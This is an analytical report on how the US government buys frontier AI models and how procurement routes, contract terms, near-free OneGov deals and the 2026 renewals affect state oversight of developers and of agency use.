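# Government procurement of frontier AI and its effect on state oversight

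## How do governments buy frontier AI, and what counts as oversight?

Government procurement of frontier AI is the purchase of the most capable general-purpose AI models by defence, intelligence and civilian agencies. Few companies, known as frontier developers, train such models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In 2025 all four agreed to build prototypes for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The federal government also tests their models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, and its legislators and regulators set the rules the companies must follow. The state is now a customer of firms it is also supposed to oversee. It may become too dependent on a supplier to discipline it, or it may use contracts to obtain what it could not obtain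 through legislation.

### Two kinds of oversight

"Oversight" has two meanings in this debate, and people often confuse them. Oversight of developers is the state's power to inspect, constrain or penalise the companies that build AI models. A law obliging OpenAI to report security breaches would be an example. Oversight of government use is the set of checks that legislatures, courts, auditors and inspectors place on what agencies do with those models. A congressional committee would be exercising this kind of oversight if it asked an intelligence agency what it had used ChatGPT for.

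A single contract can strengthen the state's oversight of AI developers while weakening limits on how government agencies use their models. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause for AI products. The law firm McGuireWoods lists new duties the clause would place on vendors for disclosure, security and performance, all of which would give the state more control over developers. The clause would also take precedence over the vendor's own terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), quotes draft wording that would stop an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This would remove a limit on what agencies can do with the models.

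A developer's usage policy limits what customers may do with its models. It can restrain a government agency, but no legislature wrote it and the company can change it, so it is at best a private substitute for public oversight. Some critics of military AI dislike it for that reason. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that she found it worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the obligations of states (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

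### How a model reaches an agency

Tillipman writes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that vendors routinely restrict what government customers do with their products, and that how far they can go depends on the buying route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

Federal agencies ordinarily buy frontier AI through a contract with the developer or a reseller under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying. Most federal AI purchases fall under FAR Part 12, which covers products already on sale in the commercial market and limits the government's ability to demand more than other customers get. Agencies therefore start from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, and have to ask, and often pay, for broader rights. FAR Part 15 gives an agency much more room to write its own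 terms on use, data and transparency, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs disputes under either part. The vendor files a claim with the government's contracting officer and, if it loses, can appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims.

Agencies can also order from a GSA schedule, a catalogue of products on terms that GSA has negotiated in advance with a vendor or reseller. GSA's OneGov programme extends this central role by striking government-wide AI deals directly with vendors. An ordering agency inherits the master agreement and has little authority to change it. If that agreement includes the vendor's usage policy, Tillipman writes, the agency generally cannot override it. However, GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), the standard terms for commercial products, limit the vendor's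 power to change its licence after the award. The vendor may make only non-material changes on its own, and any change to the government's rights or obligations is material. A developer that tightens its usage policy during a contract therefore cannot bind the agency to the new version without the agency's agreement. This rule matters more for AI than it did for older software because developers revise their usage policies fairly often.

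The Pentagon used a different instrument, the Other Transaction (OT) agreement, for its largest frontier AI deals. In 2025 it signed OTs worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An OT is a binding contract outside the FAR that the Pentagon can use for research, prototypes and production that follows a successful prototype. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), OTs are exempt from many of the statutes and regulations on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing. Rules on procurement ethics and national security still apply. At the end of 2024, prototype projects above $500 million and follow-on production above $100 million required a written finding by Pentagon leadership and notice to Congress. The 2025 AI agreements were well below the prototype threshold.

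An other transaction (OT) agreement has almost no default terms, so the developer and the agency negotiate whether to include the developer's restrictions. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, so the parties have only the disputes process, termination rights and remedies they negotiate. It is also harder for losing bidders to object. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, generally has no jurisdiction over protests against OT awards, unless the protester argues that the agency should have used a normal procurement, or the award came from one of some multi-stage competitions that resemble one. The Court of Federal Claims hears cases it considers connected to a procurement.

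The Pentagon's recorded OT actions rose from 496 in fiscal 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal 2022. *Other Transaction Authority (OTA) Agreements* (Prince, Garland and Turner, 2025), a briefing for corporate lawyers, lists an April 2025 executive order among recent actions "mandating" their use. A prototype agreement can also lead to a much larger production contract. The Pentagon may give that contract to the same company without a new competition if it awarded the prototype competitively and the project succeeded, as Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* explains.

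This flexibility mainly weakens oversight of government use. Jack Poulson, who writes a newsletter on military and intelligence contracting, found that OTs are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal awards, and said this was partly why an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command went unreported there. Congress receives regular reports on OTs, but after reviewing 18 weapon systems that had used prototype agreements, GAO recommended that the Pentagon systematically track the production contracts that result from those agreements, and the Pentagon agreed.

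Even the wording of an agreement can be hard to establish. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's AI contract documents only by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the contract they signed.

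Other agencies never sign anything with a developer. They already rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and they add an AI model from the provider's cloud marketplace to their existing account. The agency's contract is with the cloud provider or its reseller, and that contract sets the disputes process. The developer's terms reach the agency only as far as the provider passes them on. Similarly, when an agency adds Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to its office software, the existing agreement covers the new feature. Tillipman observes that the default commercial terms usually stay in place because changing the AI terms would mean reopening the whole deal.

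Cloud services sold to federal agencies normally also need authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that checks whether they are secure enough to protect government data. The check does not cover whether a model gives dangerous answers or whether an agency is using it for a proper purpose, so authorisation should not count as oversight in either of the senses above, except on security.

The most indirect route is through an integrator, a company that builds a developer's model into its own product and sells that product to the government. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, and that it had got there through the data-analysis company Palantir. Anthropic also had its own OT with the Pentagon, but that agreement may not have governed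 what soldiers did with Claude inside Palantir's software. As Tillipman points out, the rights in such a case may lie in a private agreement between developer and integrator. The developer can enforce that agreement against the integrator, but has a much weaker claim on the government.

An older software case shows how weak a vendor's position can be when it sells to the government through a reseller. Avue Technologies had licensed its software to the Department of Health and Human Services through a GSA reseller, and it accused the department of breaching the licence. In January 2022 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals suggested that the licence did bind the government, but declined to hear the claim because a licence is not a procurement contract. The law firm Wiley reported the ruling in *Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor Who Delivered Software Through GSA Reseller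 Cannot Pursue Claim Directly Against the Government* (2022). A federal appeals court vacated the dismissal in 2024 and sent the case back, so the board's ruling is better read as a warning to vendors than as settled law. Vendors usually get around the problem by having the reseller, which does hold a contract, bring the claim on their behalf.

### What a vendor can do about a breach

A developer that believes a private customer is violating its usage policy would probably suspend the account. GSA's standard terms don't allow it to do this to a government agency. If it believes the agency is in breach, it must pursue its rights under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute, and must keep supplying the product in the meantime.

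This duty to keep performing predates frontier AI. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) already required a contractor to "proceed diligently" while a dispute was pending. Training slides from the Public Contracting Institute's *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024) describe the requirement as a reminder that "one of the parties is Uncle Sam". Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains that the government needs the contractor to keep supporting the mission during the dispute.

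The government can end a commercial contract at will, but the vendor cannot. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026), an agency may terminate for cause, when the contractor has failed to perform, or for its own convenience, which requires no fault. After a termination for convenience, the agency pays for the work done and for charges that result directly from the termination, but not for the profit the vendor expected on the remaining work.

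A vendor that wins a dispute with the government usually gets money. GSA's terms rule out injunctions against the government unless a statute explicitly provides for them, so the vendor cannot normally get an order to stop the contested use. A payment months or years later is a reasonable remedy for an unpaid invoice or too many users on one licence, but a poor one for a breach of a usage policy. If an agency ran a prohibited surveillance task on a subscription it had paid for, the people harmed would be third parties, and the developer might struggle to identify a loss of its own.

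Contract terms still have some effect. The Pentagon has pressed vendors to accept an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's usage policy. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement adopted that standard and cited specific laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman grants that repeating the law in a contract does not change the law, but notes that it can add a remedy. OpenAI generally could not sue over violations of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the government had breached their agreement.

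An OT could in principle give a developer stronger rights, including a right to terminate. Even that right would give the developer limited control, because it would have to withdraw the technology altogether, and could do so only after the use it objected to had taken place.

A developer has a better chance of stopping a use beforehand through its safety stack, the set of technical safeguards that includes refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and access controls. OpenAI says that under its Pentagon agreement it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, the models run only in the cloud, and its own security-cleared staff take part. If that is accurate, OpenAI could block a request immediately, which no disputes process can do. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and the parties have not published the language that would settle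 whether OpenAI's discretion prevails when the stack blocks a lawful use.

### Four hypotheses

Four claims about the effects of government buying recur in this debate. They are compatible. For example, an agency might have leverage over a vendor before it signs a contract and be dependent on that vendor three years later.

The dependence hypothesis is that agencies come to rely on a developer so heavily that they cannot leave. The usual term is lock-in, which means that switching suppliers would do the buyer more harm than good. The hypothesis would gain support if an agency kept using a model after its own leadership had ordered it removed, or accepted a steep price rise at renewal because it had no alternative. Evidence against it would include agencies replacing one model with another within weeks and continuing to work. Officials' statements are weaker evidence than their actions, but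 a senior official's admission to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive deserves more weight because it hurt the Pentagon's own bargaining position.

Softer regulation would mean that officials go easier on developers because the state is their customer. The best evidence would be a rule, investigation or penalty that officials dropped or narrowed while citing the company's importance as a supplier. Evidence against it would be officials treating suppliers and non-suppliers equally firmly, or imposing new legal duties on companies in the middle of large contracts. This is the hardest of the four to test because a government that dislikes regulating AI for ideological or economic reasons would behave in much the same way. Light regulation alongside heavy buying is therefore weak evidence, and a test would need to compare either different companies or regulation before and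 after a contract.

The third hypothesis is that developers loosen their usage policies to win or keep government business. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reported OpenAI's position in June 2025 that the Pentagon had to comply with its usage policies. Eight months later OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes". That looks like a response to pressure from a buyer, but OpenAI had already deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, before the award. A developer might have relaxed its rules in anticipation of contracts, or for reasons of its own. Relaxations that match what a buyer had asked for would support the hypothesis, and a developer that held its position and lost the business would be a counterexample. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply chain risk in February 2026 after it refused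 such terms (a federal judge overturned the designation in August). Developers can also loosen safeguards without changing their published policies. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems as part of their agreements.

The hopeful hypothesis, leverage, is that a large customer can demand testing, audits, incident reports or security measures that no statute requires. A contract would support this hypothesis if it required a developer to do something new for safety and the agency enforced the requirement. Clauses that describe what the company already does would not be enough, and a buyer that used its bargaining power to get safeguards removed would be evidence for the opposite. Tillipman is sceptical. She argues that the commercial purchasing routes that make it hard for a company to enforce limits on use also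 make it hard for agencies to secure transparency, audit rights and protection against lock-in. She also argues that punishing a company for bargaining teaches others to accept whatever terms they are offered, including poor ones. Her argument applies most strongly to Part 12 purchases and schedule orders, where commercial terms are the default. It is weaker for OTs, where the government is free to ask for safety conditions and their absence would reflect what it chose to bargain for.

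## How big a customer has government become?

A buyer's leverage depends partly on how much it spends. The US government's publicly reported spending on frontier models is very small compared with what their developers earn from other customers, even though government staff now use the models widely.

### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) manages the four $200 million prototype agreements. CDAO (2025) announced them together on 14 July, although OpenAI had received its agreement a month earlier. OpenAI presented the work as mainly administrative, citing examples such as health care for service members and cyber defence, but the official notice also mentions warfighting.

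The agreements cover much more than access to software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents. The companies agreed to brief officials on how their models perform, take part in simulated crises, forecast the risks of their next models and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets and its plans for adopting AI.

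The $200 million announced for each company is a ceiling, the most the government may pay under the agreement. An obligation is money it has legally committed, and an outlay is money it has paid. When the Department of War announced OpenAI's award, it obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling. Its notice for Google lists the same sum. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, shows $2.0 million for Anthropic. It also lists an agreement worth up to $1,999,998 with AIQ Phase LLC, which appears to be the xAI award because its number directly follows the other three. The four initial commitments therefore total about $8 million, against announced ceilings of $800 million.

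The rest of the money could have followed quickly, since OpenAI's contract was due to finish in July 2026, while some other large Pentagon technology contracts spread their headline value over a decade (Breaking Defense, 2025). But HigherGov's record for OpenAI, last modified on 31 March 2026, still shows total obligations of $2.0 million. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date to June 2027 and raised the recorded potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The Anthropic record dates from August 2025, so it can't show whether more money followed.

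In October 2025, OpenAI signed a much less publicised one-year agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training". It was worth $3.5 million, all of which HigherGov lists as obligated. On these records, the agreement committed more money to OpenAI than the contract with a headline value of $200 million.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Use has grown much faster than these sums suggest. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use approved commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic.

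GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had 1.5 million daily users in June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and almost 1.7 million users in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, more than 2 million people, about two-thirds of the intended audience, had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures don't form a single trend because they mix daily and weekly counts.

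Much of this use may be light. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. If a developer charges by usage, 2 million occasional users could bring in less revenue than a far smaller group running agents all day.

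Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks. It ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform, and Tillipman notes that it was reportedly generating proposed targets there for the Iran campaign. The Pentagon then made deals with Anthropic's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported at the end of February 2026 that xAI had a deal for Grok. OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February, lets the company place its engineers with combat commands to help staff use the system.

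On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reported that it later added Oracle. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) says the agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for its classified environments.

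The list of eight overstates the amount of new business. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had already announced. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) found it unclear whether the new agreements changed much for them.

| Company | 2025 prototype award | GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
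|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Planned, then dropped | First through Palantir; being replaced in 2026 |
| Google | Yes | December 2025 | May 2026 agreement |
| OpenAI | Yes | August 2026 | February 2026 agreement, listed again in May |
| xAI / SpaceX | Yes | August 2026 | February 2026 deal; SpaceX listed in May |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No | No model reported | Earlier work; May 2026 agreements |
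| Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | No | No model reported | May 2026 agreements |

In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said that all of the Palantir work had moved months earlier and that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael has an interest in making the switch look easy, and Vincent gives no independent measure of how much work has moved.

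Palantir is one of several intermediaries. CDAO also offers models through Ask Sage, which powers an Army workspace for language models, and through Advana, the Pentagon's data analytics platform. A developer can earn money through such platforms without appearing in the award data as the Pentagon's contractor.

### The government's share of developer revenue

A $200 million ceiling over two years averages at most $100 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annual run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Pentagon's maximum would be about 0.15% of that. This comparison is only for scale, because the Pentagon had cancelled the contract by then, according to Fortune (2026).

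The share was larger when the Pentagon made the awards. OpenAI's revenue run rate was $10 billion in June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). At that rate, $100 million a year from the Pentagon would have been 1% of revenue, and the full $200 million ceiling spent within a year would have been 2%. The Pentagon actually obligated $2 million, or 0.02%. The earliest comparable figure for Anthropic is from February 2026, when Fortune reported that the company was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. The Pentagon's maximum would be about 0.6% of that.

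Adding the rest of the federal government doesn't change the picture much. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI, with $7.2 billion obligated, or roughly $2.9 billion a year. Even if Anthropic had won every dollar, that would equal only about 4% of its July 2026 run rate. The count misses AI bought under contracts that don't use the term, such as an office software subscription, and includes a great deal of work unrelated to frontier models.

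### Why developers want the business anyway

Developers compete for government work despite these sums, and OpenAI has even agreed to waive its licence fee for public agencies, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). They compete partly because the government's choices also bind its contractors. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven. Fortune judged the loss of the $200 million contract minor and was more concerned about how many other businesses would have to stop using Claude. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) argued that the dispute endangered more than $60 billion of venture investment in the company.

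Anthropic's revenue growth suggests these fears were exaggerated, at least in the short run. Its reported run rate in July was more than three times the annual revenue Fortune had cited in February. But some contractors may have been waiting for the courts to rule, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

Government work also brings security credentials, which help a developer sell to other agencies. Anthropic promoted its "accredited" enterprise product alongside models built for government when it announced its award. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI announced its award together with the news that its products were available for purchase. The GSA describes a place on its schedule as a "trusted path into the federal marketplace". It is harder to establish whether banks or hospitals treat Pentagon approval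 as a reason to buy, and vendors' press releases are poor evidence that they do.

The value of political goodwill is clearest in the case of Anthropic, which lost it. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products because of a disagreement over a contract worth at most $100 million a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "ideological lunatic" at a Senate hearing. The next day, the White House's science and technology director publicly endorsed the agreements with Anthropic's competitors. This is good evidence that refusing the Pentagon can harm a company, but it doesn't show that companies that sign get better treatment from regulators.

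Suppliers do get access to Pentagon staff, however. OpenAI says it will join a working group the Pentagon is planning, made up of frontier developers, cloud providers and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. The 2025 agreements also provide for strategy discussions. Both give suppliers a chance to influence what the Pentagon buys next.

The best figures support the case for expected growth. Denford and colleagues found that obligations on new AI contracts rose from $675 million in their previous sample to $7.2 billion. The later sample covers about 30 months and the earlier one about 20, so the monthly rate grew roughly sevenfold. The contracts' potential value rose even faster, from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and the Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the latest total. Developers have reason to be careful with the $91.8 billion figure, because the government had obligated less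 than 8% of it and the 2025 awards show how long a contract ceiling can go unused.

Government spending on AI still has plenty of room to grow. Federal technology spending totals about $140 billion a year, according to Fortune, and AI accounts for a small part of it. A prototype can lead directly to a production contract, so a company that accepts $2 million now may gain a strong position for a much larger deal.

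### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI's award record from 31 March 2026, a month after the amendment for classified networks, shows no significant new money. It doesn't show whether the Pentagon paid for that work under another agreement, left the payment out of the public data, or had not yet committed any funds.

The contract documents don't show how big a customer government has become, either. Later versions of the 2025 agreements added items to what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network contract. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon's own data on such agreements also needs improving. Payments from an integrator such as Palantir to a developer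 are private, and any purchases by intelligence agencies may be entirely classified.

Secret spending would have to be very large to make government a major source of income for the biggest developers. To reach even 1% of Anthropic's reported run rate, an agency would need to pay it $650 million a year, more than six times the annual maximum under the 2025 award. But for a startup such as Reflection, a classified contract worth tens of millions of dollars could be a large part of its income, and the public record might not show it.

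## Do near-free government deals create dependence?

Government spending on frontier AI looks small partly because developers have been selling their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA announced three offers under OneGov: OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic's Claude at $1 for all three branches of government, and Google's Gemini at $0.47. Critics predicted that agencies would come to rely on these products and pay heavily for them later. The first renewals, in autumn 2026, provide some evidence on whether the critics were right.

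### What agencies got

The price covered a whole agency, however many people worked there. *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025), a law-firm briefing, gives the usual commercial price as $20 to $35 per user per month. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year.

Other vendors then offered lower prices. The catalogue in GSA's *OneGov IT* lists xAI's Grok at $0.42 per organisation, the search tool Perplexity at $0.25 per agency, and Microsoft's Copilot free for the first year. It also lists Claude at $1 per user rather than per agency, so Anthropic seems to have changed its offer. Even at that price, an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid only $10,000.

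By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA later put the number at roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Many of them may never have used the tools. OpenAI counted just over 1 million users across federal, state and local government combined.

GSA (2026) credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings. That is $400 for each employee with access, or about the price of a year's commercial subscription, which suggests that GSA valued every available licence at list price. If so, the total includes savings on software that many employees never opened and that their agencies might never have bought.

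### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, the company behind the Army's workspace for language models, protested the OpenAI and Anthropic offers to GAO within days. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that Ask Sage then also challenged Google's offer. The company argued that the prices broke the rules on buying commercial products and would lock agencies in. It also said that bidders would find it harder to compete later because nobody knew what the products would cost after the first year. Ask Sage sells AI tools to the same agencies, so it had a commercial reason to object.

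GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests on 18 December 2025 without considering whether the prices were lawful. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the decision on Claude, depends on how GSA had arranged the deal. The reseller Carahsoft already had Claude on its GSA schedule contract, and GSA introduced the $1 offer by amending the price list. GAO reviews contract awards, but it generally treats later amendments as contract administration, which it does not review. It makes an exception when an amendment takes a contract beyond its original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can use the exception. Ask Sage was only a supplier to Carahsoft.

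This makes OneGov prices hard to challenge. Carahsoft's contract covers products from more than 300 companies, and any of them would probably face the same obstacle if it objected to a competitor's promotional price. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained of "exploitative loopholes" in Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). His description is partisan, but the dismissals left the question of lock-in unanswered.

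### How a cheap trial could lock an agency in

Tillipman argues that the OneGov offers can make agencies dependent even without the technical barriers that often cause software lock-in, such as a file format that other programs can't read. Employees get used to one model and build up saved projects in it. Teams then write the model into their procedures, so changing it means retraining people and testing and rewriting those procedures. The agency may also lose the staff who could do the work without the tool or judge whether another tool would do it better. FedScoop reported that Tillipman used herself as an example, telling a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to destroy her Claude account.

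Tillipman compares the offers to loss leaders, products a shop sells below cost to bring in customers. In government contracting this is called "buying-in", and the Federal Acquisition Regulation contains a warning about it because the seller may recover its losses on later contracts. In March 2026 she therefore advised agencies to secure the later price and their exit rights before adopting a product, because, she wrote, they would lose their current leverage when the contracts came up for renewal.

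In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, said vendors wanted agencies to build workflows on their products so that leaving would be too much trouble once the price rose. He also complained that agencies had to pay for integration themselves. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, answered that an agency paying full price for its licences would have had the same integration costs. That is a fair defence of the first year's budget, but it doesn't address renewal, when an agency that wants to switch products may have to pay for integration again.

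Suppose, for illustration, that moving one employee to an equally good rival product costs $120 in retraining and lost time, and that the next contract runs for two years. The agency saves money by staying as long as the incumbent charges less than $120 extra per user over those two years, so the incumbent can charge up to $60 per user per year more than the rival. Across 3.5 million users, that could be worth up to $210 million a year to the incumbent.

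In general, the largest annual premium is the switching cost divided by the length of the contract in years. A longer contract lowers the annual premium but leaves the total unchanged. In this example, the premium would add between 14% and 25% to the commercial prices Bell gives. That is a substantial sum for taxpayers, though far less than the "a million dollars a minute" that Horton feared $1 a year would become.

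The result depends heavily on the inputs. $120 pays for perhaps two hours of a federal employee's time, and someone with a year's worth of custom workflows could easily lose more time than that by switching. But if only 1 million people use the product, the annual total falls to $60 million. A rival could also offer to cover the cost of switching, and employees who already use both products would have little to relearn.

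### The 2026 renewals

If agencies were locked in, vendors should have been able to charge them more than a competitor would. A price rise from $1 is not by itself evidence of lock-in, because an introductory price ends whether or not the customer can switch vendors.

OpenAI renewed first, with a 27-month agreement starting on 1 October 2026. It gives agencies 50% off the price of tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers measure use, and requires no minimum spending. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The waiver saves agencies $180 per user per year, three times the premium in the example.

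Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then, on 27 October, agreed to a 40% discount on tokens, also with no minimum. Google has not raised its price. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported in November that the $0.47 offer would continue through February 2027.

| Product | Original offer | Terms after the autumn 2026 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until 31 December 2028; no minimum |
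| Claude | $1 per agency, later listed as $1 per user | 40% off tokens; no minimum |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged until 28 February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per organisation | Original offer due to run until 14 March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Original offer due to run until 31 March 2027 |

So far, vendors don't appear to be exploiting captive customers. OpenAI offers the same discount to state, local and tribal governments, which were not eligible for the $1 deal, so federal agencies are not paying a higher rate because they have come to rely on the product. OpenAI may be keeping the rate low to attract those new customers, with the aim of raising it once they depend on the product too. In that case, the renewal at the end of 2028 will be more revealing.

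Competition from Google probably helped. As long as Gemini costs almost nothing, the incumbent in the example could charge only about $60 per user per year in total before the agency had a financial reason to leave. An agency that spends much more than this on ChatGPT must either think it is the better product or face higher switching costs than I assumed.

Dependence could still become expensive because of how much agencies buy. A heavy user costs an agency nothing extra under a subscription, but under token pricing the bill grows with every task staff give the model. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites Gartner analysts who say the costs are hard to predict because vendors reveal too little about how they count and bill tokens. Forrester's Tracy Woo warns that a few power users can account for a disproportionate share of the spending. GSA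 has advised agencies to set usage limits, according to ProPublica, which likens the AI offers to a free Microsoft security upgrade that led to higher subscription fees.

A percentage discount also gives limited protection if the vendor raises its list price. Before the renewals, Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*). Agencies' bills for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on the day OpenAI's new terms took effect, will be better evidence than the discounts.

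The Department of Health and Human Services provides evidence both for and against dependence. It was the first to take up the $1 ChatGPT offer. In October 2026 it announced that it intended to buy Claude models without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). A year of cheap ChatGPT evidently hadn't tied it to OpenAI. But agencies normally justify buying without a competition by arguing that only one supplier can meet their needs, which leaves them in a weak negotiating position.

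### GSA's case for pooled buying

GSA believes OneGov gives the government more leverage. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its buying arm, says that when agencies negotiate separately, they get different terms and lose the weight of buying as a single customer. She also presents each additional AI vendor as a source of choice and competition. Her colleague Lawrence Hale told FedScoop that GSA made the first offers temporary so that agencies could try the products at low risk.

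The renewals give this argument some support, but the part about pooling is weaker than it sounds. A large buyer usually gets concessions by promising a large order or threatening to withhold one. Under the new agreements, agencies don't commit to buying anything. They remain free to leave, which is valuable, but GSA has no guaranteed revenue to offer in exchange for concessions such as audit rights or safety tests.

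Pooling may also make contracts harder to enforce. Horton wanted the agency that uses a product to have "the hammer" when the vendor falls short, and he worried that GSA's contracting officers would stand between the two. Hale replied that agencies still deal directly with vendors on implementation and support. That should help with a technical fault, but an individual agency has little power to change the terms of a master agreement.

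Having several vendors is the better safeguard against dependence. Staff who can open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on the same computer are less likely to become attached to one of them, and an agency can compare the results before it renews. According to Lawfare, GSA's draft AI clause would also guarantee portability. That should make it easier for an agency to move its data, but it would do less to change staff habits.

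An agency that buys from several vendors can still become dependent on AI models in general. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency withdrew every approved model, some of its staff would probably keep using unapproved ones. The government can credibly threaten to replace OpenAI with Google, but it would struggle to do without both, so it has more leverage over a single company than over a practice that all the developers share.

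### What happened when the government removed Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed Claude from its schedule and from USAi.gov, the platform where agencies try out AI models. A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and on 3 April GSA (2026) announced that it was restoring Claude. *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported that government employees who had lost access soon began receiving notices that they could log back in.

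Civilian agencies could therefore cut off a frontier model quickly, at least for a few weeks. This was an easy test because they could use ChatGPT and Gemini for almost nothing. The interruption also lasted only five weeks, so people could postpone difficult work, particularly if they expected a court to reverse the decision. There is little public evidence of how much harm the interruption caused.

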